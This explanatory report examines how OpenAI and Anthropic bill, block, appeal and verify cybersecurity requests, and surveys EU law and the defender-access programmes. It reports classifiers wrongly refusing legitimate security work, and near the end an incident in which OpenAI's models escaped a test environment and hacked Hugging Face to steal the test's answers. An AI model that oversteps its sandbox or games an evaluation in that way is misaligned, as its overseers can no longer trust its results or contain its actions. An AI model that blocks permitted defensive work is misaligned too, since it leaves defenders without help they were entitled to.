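In June 2026, Anthropic bore it whenever the block came before any output. In the version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* published that month, the company told developers that it would not charge for such a refusal or count it against their rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. It has since changed both rules. Anthropic now counts every refusal against the rate limits and charges for some of them, depending on the category:

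| When the block happens | Cybersecurity | Biology, LLM development, or extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | No charge | Normal charge |
| Partway through the answer | Normal charge for the request and the output so far | Same |

If another model then answers, the customer pays for that answer at the second model's rates. A tester whose exploit request is blocked immediately on Fable 5 pays only for the Opus 4.8 answer. If the block comes after Fable has written 3,000 tokens, the tester pays Fable's rates for the request and those tokens, plus the charge for the Opus 4.8 answer. When a standard answer arrives all at once, Anthropic leaves out Fable's partial text, so the customer pays for output they never see.

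Switching models would normally add another charge. To save work on long conversations, Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the earlier text, called a prompt cache, and charges less when the model reuses it. The second model can't use the first model's cache and has to build its own. Anthropic credits customers for the extra charge, except after a refusal by its small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who sends a million variations of a forbidden request will get a large bill. But innocent customers whose requests are blocked by mistake can also be charged, so Anthropic limited the charges to the categories where it had measured the fewest false positives as of September 2026.

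The exemption for cybersecurity is therefore indirect evidence that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers make more mistakes than its classifiers for the three billed categories. It also lets attackers test the cybersecurity safeguards, up to their rate limits, without paying for immediate blocks. Wrongly blocked requests count toward the same limits, so a long run of them can use up capacity that an honest security team needs for the rest of its work.

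## Telling users why and hearing appeals

A user who thinks a flag was a mistake can respond in four ways. They can give feedback on a response to tell the company it handled one request badly, or ask it to lift a temporary restriction early. They can also appeal a warning, suspension or ban, or apply for verified access to do higher-risk work in future. Applying for verified access doesn't settle whether the earlier flag was right.

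Success with one of these may not help with the others. A penetration tester who clicks thumbs-down on a refusal may help OpenAI tune its classifiers but still doesn't get an answer. A banned user who wins an appeal gets the account back, but a classifier may block the same request again.

| What the user wants | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To report a wrongly blocked request | Thumbs-down button, where available; Support if it keeps happening. No time limit | False-positive form for verified professionals. No time limit |
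| To lift a temporary restriction | In the API, contact Support before the seven days end. No time limit for a reply | "Request a review" button for an organisation on hold. No time limit |
| To appeal a warning, suspension or ban | Link in the notification email; web forms for warnings and bans if the email is missing. Ten business days, on a page for UK users | Email for a warning, a form for a ban. No time limit |
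| To apply again for verified access | Retry if the verification page offers it. No time limit | Reapply after seven days. Decision in two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one; no target for the highest |

An API restriction at OpenAI lasts seven days, and Anthropic makes rejected applicants wait seven days before trying again. Neither period is a deadline for the company to reply. Anthropic also warns that decisions on its middle tier currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

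OpenAI sends a separate appeal link with each decision, so a user who receives two sanctions has to choose the right link. OpenAI asks for account details and an explanation of why the decision was wrong. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and warns that replies are slower than usual after a recent launch.

Anthropic's false-positive form is the closest thing to an appeal against a single block. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a new member, asks members to first check that they are using the approved organisation's account and that the work isn't prohibited. If the block still looks wrong, they can submit the details, and Anthropic's team will review "the specific block".

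An unverified programmer who only wants to complain about one blocked question may be invited to apply for wider access. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a user's post, reproduces the message that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, displayed after blocking a harmless question about git configuration. The message gave the category of the block and linked to a form for the verification programme.

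### How the channels compare with a fair appeal

A fair appeal needs notice of the decision, a specific reason, a human reviewer, a deadline and a remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic both give reasonably good notice. OpenAI emails users about warnings, suspensions and closures, and Anthropic tells people at login if it has put their organisation on hold. However, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons".

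Users who aren't told the specific reason for a restriction have to guess what to explain. OpenAI asks people who appeal for relevant information about their account activity, but someone who has sent 2,000 prompts in a month can't tell which of them matter. OpenAI's list of what to include doesn't mention proof of ownership or permission. Asking for it would probably help, because a reviewer could read a testing contract and check it with the client, which a classifier can't do in the middle of a conversation.

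It is less clear whether a person always decides the appeal. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can investigate a disputed ban, and OpenAI staff have told users that a review team will assess their appeals, but neither company promises on its appeal page that a person will decide every case. Anthropic's verification programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but this review is for monitoring members and gives them no right to a hearing.

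The only general deadline is in OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a page for British users, which says the company aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, or longer for complex reports. The page deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, so it may not cover a programmer's cybersecurity warning. A review that took ten business days would also be too slow for a seven-day API restriction, which would end first.

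OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action if an appeal succeeds. This restores the account, but a tester may already have lost a contract while waiting, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's appeal page offers compensation. Anthropic slightly reduces the harm of a ban by letting users export their data while they wait, although it may limit the export depending on the violation.

### Users' accounts of mistaken "cyber abuse" sanctions

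The complaints below are the users' own accounts, from OpenAI's community forum. People who won their appeals have less reason to post there.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, the user sergeykomlev described building an export tool for an online business product. The tool let logged-in users and administrators copy account records and settings from one internal system to another. Codex wrote the code without objection, and the user tested it in an isolated environment. About a day later, OpenAI sent the user a cyber abuse warning.

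The user appealed and explained the project. OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt, the part of its policy or the behaviour to avoid. When the user wrote to Support again, Support treated the first decision as final. The user still had the account but didn't know how to continue building ordinary features such as backups and data migration.

If the account is accurate, the mistake may have happened because a tool that copies many users' records looks a lot like a tool for stealing them. The main difference is who owns the system. The user explained this difference to OpenAI in the appeal, but couldn't tell whether the reviewer had disbelieved the explanation, overlooked it or objected to something else.

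The earlier complaint from horiyuko157, who reported a warning after ordinary web-page work, got a more informative reply. An OpenAI employee said that only a manual review could confirm the cause, but warned that details of the detection might not be available even afterwards. The user had also complained about AI handling the review, writing that "your agent just said 'No'".

*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* describes a more serious case. A recruiter pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security, and OpenAI deactivated the account. Such résumés would naturally describe break-ins and exploits the candidates had carried out for clients. OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no more requests about the case. The recruiter had seen the same sentence quoted in unrelated cases and concluded that no human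 had reviewed the appeal. That is weak evidence, since human reviewers use templates too, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by addressing the résumés in its reply.

*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* describes a harder case. A user reported that OpenAI deactivated a Pro account on 21 June 2026 after a development team scanned its own app and servers for vulnerabilities. This was real security testing, so the classifier may have identified the activity correctly. The appeal depended on whether the team owned the systems, and OpenAI rejected it.

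Moderation outside cybersecurity frustrates users too. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions about generative AI tools, found that users were often frustrated by moderation failures and by the support they got afterwards.

### Why companies withhold reasons

Explaining a flag in detail can teach an attacker how to avoid the next one. If a company tells an intruder that a request to hide failed logins caused the warning, the intruder can do that step by hand and use the AI for the rest. An attacker with several accounts could collect many such explanations and work out roughly where the limits are. Similarly, telling someone which feature of an identity document looked false would help a forger.

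The strength of this argument depends on what the user already knows. If the model visibly refused a request, the attacker already knows that the request caused trouble, so naming it in a warning reveals little. But Codex answered sergeykomlev's request normally, and the warning came a day later. Naming that request would reveal something about the checks OpenAI runs after the model has answered, so the company has a better reason not to name it.

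Withholding the reason for a warning also tends to hurt innocent users more than attackers, who can often guess it. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argued in a complaint about YouTube that users without enough information can do little to challenge a mistaken decision.

Sergeykomlev suggested that OpenAI should disclose at least the conversation or request, the section of the policy and a brief description of the behaviour. These carry different risks:

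| Possible reason | Value to an innocent user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Section of the policy | Some, if the section is narrow | Very little |
| Conversation or date | High, because the user can look at the work again | Some, especially if the model had answered normally |
| General behaviour, such as bulk copying of records | High | Some |
| Exact words or score that caused the flag | Often little more than the general behaviour | High |

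OpenAI could probably give the first three in most cases. It could warn a user that Tuesday's work on an export tool resembled unauthorised copying of customer data. The user could then reply with evidence that they own the system. A thief who received the same warning would learn only that OpenAI treats copying customer data as a sign of theft. If OpenAI suspects a professional attacker, it could reasonably disclose less and have a second person check the decision.

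Anthropic has partly explained why it refuses verification. An October version of its Cyber Verification Program page listed factors such as the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could confirm their identity, and the risk of others gaining access to the model. A rejected applicant would still have to guess which factor applied. Telling them which one would help much more, and would rarely reveal how Anthropic had checked it.

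### Verification decisions that Support can't change

OpenAI is stricter about verification for its defender programme. It says its support team cannot override a decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind the result. Applicants can try again if the verification page allows it, but a second attempt doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI has a good security reason to limit Support's powers. If any employee who answers messages could approve an applicant, attackers would try to get past the identity check by persuasion or impersonation. But this doesn't justify having nobody else hear appeals. OpenAI could let Support pass disputed cases to a small team with the authority to correct them.

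Users have instead described being sent in a loop. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a defender who had been in the programme since April set up a new account and passed the identity check. OpenAI then said the identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible", which are two different problems, and told the user to contact Support.

Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reported losing access in July only because the account no longer had an eligible paid plan. After buying the Pro plan, the user tried to verify again several times, but the page kept prompting for another attempt. OpenAI told the user by email to contact Support about errors, but Support said it couldn't override the result. In a third thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone replied that verification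 did not support "retries or appeals", although the page had prompted the user to retry. OpenAI's current instructions allow some retries.

OpenAI has said it was at fault for at least one set of problems. The company corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its defender programme. It wrote, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It has not published how many accounts were affected.

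OpenAI emailed the affected members and asked them to apply again under its current eligibility requirements, with no guarantee of approval. It didn't make clear whether the original fault had let people in without a proper check. If it had, asking them to verify again was sensible. But members who had followed every instruction still lost access while they waited. OpenAI could have given them a short grace period with closer monitoring, or at least a deadline for its decision.

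### Published figures on appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has the latest figures, and its *Platform Security* (2025) and an August update (2025) have earlier ones. The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
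| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures cover bans for all reasons, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many cybersecurity bans were mistaken. The rise in reversals could mean Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned a different mix of users.

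Users appealed only about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in early 2026. Anthropic reversed 0.4% of all bans, which probably understates the error rate because some innocent users will have given up without appealing. Applying the 11% reversal rate of appeals to every ban would suggest about 1.2 million mistakes. That is almost certainly too many, because people who create thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each ban.

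The figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much work human review would take. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, they would need about 66,000 hours, or roughly 66 people working full time for six months. That seems affordable for a company of Anthropic's size, though difficult cybersecurity cases would take much longer than ten minutes.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government data requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It links to EU reports that include information on complaints, but the sanctions in those reports are hard to compare because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. Neither company appears to publish separate figures for cybersecurity appeals.

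### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry, store or help people find information, contains several protections that flagged users want. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they suspend or close an account because the user provided illegal or forbidden content. The requirement also applies when they suspend part of a service, which might include access to one model.

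Article 20 also requires online platforms to offer an internal system for handling complaints about decisions such as account suspensions, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

How far these articles apply to AI chatbots is unsettled. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform also makes it available to the public. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it has to store prompts for users to continue their conversations. They consider it partly a platform too, because users can publish custom versions called GPTs. They cite other scholars who argue that a chatbot isn't a host because the model, not the user, produces the text.

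On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that OpenAI must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027. These include independent audits and yearly assessments of risks to fundamental rights.

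Such audits might reveal a poor appeals system, but the designation alone doesn't give a banned user a right to reasons. The DSA is unclear on whether a search engine is a hosting service, as Lorente and Gardhouse point out, so whether a banned user has that right remains an open question.

OpenAI accepts that some of these duties apply. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora as covered services, but not Codex or the API. Someone who loses their whole ChatGPT account over work in Codex could argue that the decision affects a covered service. An API customer would have a harder case, especially one with zero data retention, because the legal definition of hosting depends on storage.

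Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the law. Anthropic has too few EU users for the law's strictest rules to apply, but that doesn't exempt it from Article 17, which applies to hosting services generally.

The DSA is probably least useful to someone who fails verification. Article 17 covers restrictions based on content the user provided, and a company that can't confirm an applicant's identity isn't accusing them of providing forbidden content. Independent dispute bodies also have little experience with AI accounts. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, all about decisions on social media.

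### Rights over automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, whether or not a chatbot is a host. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then, the person can ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

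A single refused prompt would almost certainly not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A ban that stops a freelance programmer from working might be, though the programmer could probably use another company's model. The decision must also be solely automated, so the article would not cover a ban that a person had properly considered. The company would have a weaker defence if its reviewer approved every flag without looking at the conversation. Article 22 protects individuals, so a business that lost API access could not rely on it on its own behalf.

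Lawmakers are also revising the GDPR. According to the European digital rights group EDRi (2026), the Commission proposed that Article 22 no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the GDPR's existing Article 22 remains in force for now. A banned individual in the EU can cite it to ask OpenAI or Anthropic whether a person made the decision and, if not, to request human review.

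## Verifying defenders and giving them wider access

OpenAI and Anthropic let defenders prove who they are before they are flagged, instead of only appealing afterwards. The companies then relax some restrictions for them.

Verification is meant for requests like "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer or an intruder. When OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026, it argued that this ambiguity had long caused restrictions to get in the way of good-faith work, and proposed to rely on identity and trust. A company that can't tell what a request is for can still check whether the person who sent it does security work, and can hold that person responsible afterwards. A named customer with a contract has more to lose than an anonymous user, and can't escape a ban just by registering a new email address.

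Suppose 20,000 defenders and 50 attackers want a model to write exploits, and each sends about the same number of requests. About one request in 400 then comes from an attacker. If the company vets everyone first and approves 80% of the defenders and 4% of the attackers, it admits 16,000 defenders and 2 attackers. The attackers' share of requests falls 20-fold, to about one in 8,000, but the company has turned away 4,000 defenders.

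These numbers are invented, but the factor of 20 is just the defenders' approval rate divided by the attackers'. A check that attackers pass as often as defenders doesn't improve the odds, however burdensome it is. For example, an attacker can buy a hardware security key, a small device for logging in, as easily as a defender can. Companies require the keys to stop thieves from taking over the accounts of people who have already passed.

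### How the programmes developed

OpenAI started in February with a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, that let many users do high-risk work after a fairly light identity check. A smaller, invitation-only programme offered more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work. The Hacker News (2026) dates the wider Daybreak initiative to May.

In August, OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on leading models from OpenAI and other companies. The following month, OpenAI promised in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to provide $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

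Anthropic first chose a few large organisations itself. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It added 150 more in June, some of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

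Anthropic set up the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) for a wider range of professionals. The company says that in mid-2026 the program was free, had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its Claude Security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October, it relaunched the CVP with three tiers, included Mythos models in all three and moved Glasswing members to the top tier.

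### The programmes in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now both have a lower tier that individuals can join and higher ones for organisations only.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | **Blue:** code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | **Defense Access:** security operations, malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
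| Higher tier | **Red:** advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | **Red Team Access:** penetration testing, exploits, attack tools |
| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with separate approval | **Specialized Access:** authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Identity check | Identity verification for individuals, a separate review for organisations | Government photo ID and possibly a selfie, plus registration details for an organisation |
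| Account security | Hardware key for individuals, separate rules for organisations | Extra login step and weekly replacement of API keys, with more controls in higher tiers |
| Users per organisation | Those the organisation approves | No default limit for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Time to a decision | Depends on the review | Target of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
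| Data storage | Separate from Daybreak approval | Required, with limited exemptions |
| Age and region | At least 18 for individuals, some regions excluded | Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment |
| Work for clients | Staff may test systems they have permission to test, but clients can't have access | Needs separate approval |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of logging in. At least one must be a physical key that stores a login credential nobody can copy off it, so a credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement for that key. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. Members who no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval and have to repeat the identity check. If they lose every login method and recovery key, they may permanently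 lose the account.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but individual members who use GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra get the same safeguards as the public. Blue users can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only within an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. OpenAI is working to extend this access to other Blue members.

Approval for Red covers GPT-5.6-Cyber but not GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model that OpenAI announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that can find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the training included a simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI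 also tightened its identity and account requirements and added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. Organisations that use the model through the API must send requests from approved internet addresses.

Daybreak is off by default, and members turn it on with a toggle in Codex or a field in each API request. This keeps a security engineer's ordinary programming under the standard safeguards and should make it easier to tell when someone deliberately asked for the relaxed ones.

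Organisations that apply for Trusted Access for Cyber also accept the legal terms in OpenAI's enterprise application form. An organisation breaches its contract if it gives false information. It must also report suspected misuse at once and may not share its login details with outsiders. If somebody uses its access in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the organisation covers OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI may suspend access at its discretion without a refund.

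Anthropic's tiers all include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but relax the safeguards to different degrees. Each higher tier requires more security controls. Red Team Access requires accounts on the organisation's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, but Anthropic's console checks some of the settings and keeps access inactive until those settings comply.

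Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. They have to show that they are authorised to do this testing and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators.

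From 15 December, Defense Access members will need a second login step that a fake website can't capture, and they will no longer be able to use static or long-lived API keys. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires, which the current rules require within seven days. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that this system issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions. A stolen credential would be useful for much less time, but a small team may need help to set the system up.

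Anthropic also requires CVP members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic is preparing another option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

At OpenAI, approval for Daybreak doesn't change a customer's storage settings. But the company angered some Blue members in the autumn when it told them it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that OpenAI would train its models on their work and then compete with them. Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to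 prevent abuse. The difference matters to people who are paid to find flaws, because their prompts may describe flaws that nobody has reported yet.

Customers can also use these programmes through cloud companies, but the AI developer still decides whom to admit. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer Claude to customers Anthropic has verified, and Amazon Bedrock offers Daybreak to customers OpenAI has approved. Google and Microsoft were also among the first Glasswing partners, so they have used restricted models as well as distributed them. Any vetting they do for their own models is separate.

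### Removing the filters or retraining the model

A company can relax restrictions for approved users by switching off its external filters. The model itself will still refuse some requests, so the company can also retrain it to refuse fewer.

OpenAI's own test suggests that retraining matters far more for the most advanced work. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often several models complied when asked for help with tasks such as chaining exploits together, getting around a login and gaining extra privileges on a computer.

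| Model | What OpenAI had relaxed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | The external filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | An earlier cybersecurity model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Sol with extra cybersecurity training | 95.0% |

Removing the filters added half a percentage point, which could be due to chance unless the test was very large. The extra training added another 93 points. So in August, a defender who passed every check for Daybreak Blue gained almost nothing for requests like these.

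Sol refuses nearly all of these requests by itself, so the filters have very little left to stop, and the result doesn't show that they are weak. To measure the filters separately, OpenAI would have to apply them to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answers nearly everything, and count how many of its answers they catch.

The requests were also unusually aggressive. One of OpenAI's examples asked for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which a criminal could use to take over someone's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with that request. Blue may make a bigger difference in malware analysis or incident response, where the model refuses less often and the filters probably account for more of the blocked requests.

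The test measured whether the models complied, not how good their answers were. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who mainly explains flaws to developers may be better off with Sol. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600.

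Retraining also makes vetting much more important. If a thief takes over a Blue account and uses Sol, the model will still refuse about 98% of requests like those in the test. With a Red account, the thief could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completes 95% of them, and only monitoring and account security could prevent misuse. This is a good reason to restrict Red to organisations.

Red members also get fewer refusals from general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI doesn't always use a separate model to give defenders wider access. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from flagged users, so it may have trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse fewer from approved ones.

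### Three applicants

Anthropic lets bug-bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' software and collect rewards for reporting them, apply for Defense Access. It asks them for a photo ID, a description of their work and the standard account security. It doesn't require a public record for this tier, though links it can check would speed up the review. A hunter who works alone and has no published findings will probably get access, perhaps within two days, and can then use a Mythos model to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

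Approval for Daybreak Blue is less certain. An adult in a supported region with a paid plan and a hardware key can apply, but a 17-year-old would be rejected however good their work was. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a beginner has little evidence of that.

The hunter has a bigger problem if a company pays only for flaws that come with a working exploit. Anthropic puts exploit development in Red Team Access, which individuals can't join. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red either, although a few individuals have access as exceptions. Setting up a company might help, but the hunter would then have to meet the rules for testing firms.

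Now take a testing firm with six employees. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof for Red Team Access, and the firm needs only one of them in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- authority to assign numbers in that list
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST

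A firm without any of these can still apply if its business registration is at least a year old and at least two of its testers have offensive security certificates. It also needs public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. If two excellent testers left a large company eight months ago to start a firm, it would be too new to qualify this way, but a single CVE credit in the firm's name would meet the criteria for the other route. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to anyone who meets the criteria.

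Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but currently takes longer. The firm can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies. Even full approval doesn't cover the firm's main business, testing clients' systems, because the CVP is for internal use by default. The firm must also register that work as a managed service, which takes about another week. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished work. If the firm waits for CVP approval before applying to register, the process will take at least three weeks, which is longer than many small testing jobs.

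OpenAI seems to make this part easier for the firm, whose staff can use Daybreak on a client's systems with explicit permission to test them. The client can't use it directly. But the firm still needs approval for Red, and OpenAI publishes neither a target time nor a list of evidence as specific as Anthropic's. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. The firm can't easily tell in advance whether it will qualify, so promising a client work that depends on the model would be risky.

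The third applicant is a four-person security team at a hospital. Its daily work is investigating alerts, analysing suspicious files and deciding which flaws to fix first, and Defense Access covers all of that. Anthropic's two-day target is short enough to be useful even if the team applies because of a new threat. The hospital may also qualify for help from OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to essential services. It would have been a poor fit for Glasswing, because there are very few hospitals where an attack could affect 100 million people.

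The security and storage rules are more likely to cause the hospital problems. Its software must stop using long-lived API keys by 15 December. If it has a Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone on that plan, so it would need an Enterprise plan or the API to limit access to the four specialists. The logs the specialists paste into Claude may contain patients' details. If the hospital can't let Anthropic store those details, it will have to remove them first, obtain an exemption or wait for the new storage option.

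If the hospital wants to attack its own network to test its defences, Defense Access won't be enough. If an organisation uses outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply. A hospital with its own attack team could apply for Red Team Access, but it would have to document its security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance. It would also need evidence of the team's skill, such as a certificate or a redacted test report. A large hospital group might manage this, but a team of four that spends its days on alerts probably couldn't.

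### Wrongly refused and wrongly admitted

Vetting can shut out honest defenders for reasons they can't change. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing an organisation access included the risk that somebody could force it to hand that access over. Anthropic could therefore refuse a hospital because of its government, even if it trusts everyone on the hospital's security team. The risk is real, since a government that takes over the hospital's account gets the same abilities as the hospital. But the patients still need protection, and the hospital may face more attacks than one in a safer country.

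Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. This probably excludes some firms that do only defensive work for those customers.

Approved members can lose access for administrative reasons. Under Anthropic's Red Team tier, every administrator counts towards the 75-user limit. If an organisation adds a 76th user, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it removes someone. Approval covers only the organisation that applied, and Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organisations. Both companies warn that approved users may still have some legitimate work blocked.

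An attacker could pass verification by, for example, setting up a real security company, finding a minor flaw and collecting a CVE credit. Much of the evidence Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access shows that a firm exists and has skilled staff, but a criminal group can have skilled staff too. Background checks may catch people with a record, but the firm runs them itself, so they offer little protection if its owners are criminals.

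An attacker could also steal an approved account or bribe its holder, which may well be easier than setting up a fake company. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their account stolen or accepting a bribe. An organisation with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one such case in a year, and one with 25 users about 2.5%. That supports a lower cap on users for the most dangerous tier. Defense Access has no default cap, but its members can't use the full range of attack techniques.

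There appears to be no public case of an attacker passing either company's vetting. This is weak evidence that the vetting works, because the current tiers are only a few months old, a competent attacker would try to look like an ordinary customer, and neither company has much reason to publicize such a failure. OpenAI tells applicants that its measures can't prevent all misuse, though it expects them to reduce the risk substantially alongside its other safeguards. The verification fault that caused some Blue members to lose access may also have let in people who should have failed.

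The threat of legal action mainly deters people a court can reach. The unlimited liability clause in OpenAI's contract could bankrupt an established testing firm, which therefore has good reason to take it seriously, but a criminal with a forged passport in a country that won't cooperate has little to fear from it.

Companies therefore have to keep monitoring members after they join, which is harder than monitoring the public. A request for an exploit is suspicious from an ordinary account but routine from a member of Red, so the request alone is weak evidence of misuse, and the target is more useful. If an account belonging to a testing firm hired by a bank starts attacking a power company, the AI company should ask why. But it can recognise the mismatch only if it knows which systems the firm has permission to test. In its application, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone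 authorises each test, but doesn't ask for a list of the targets.

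## What wrongful blocks cost defenders

Most defenders don't belong to a verification programme, so they depend on the ordinary safeguards to let their work through. In July 2026, those safeguards blocked Hugging Face while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers, and that the models had broken in to steal the test's answers.

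### The Hugging Face investigation

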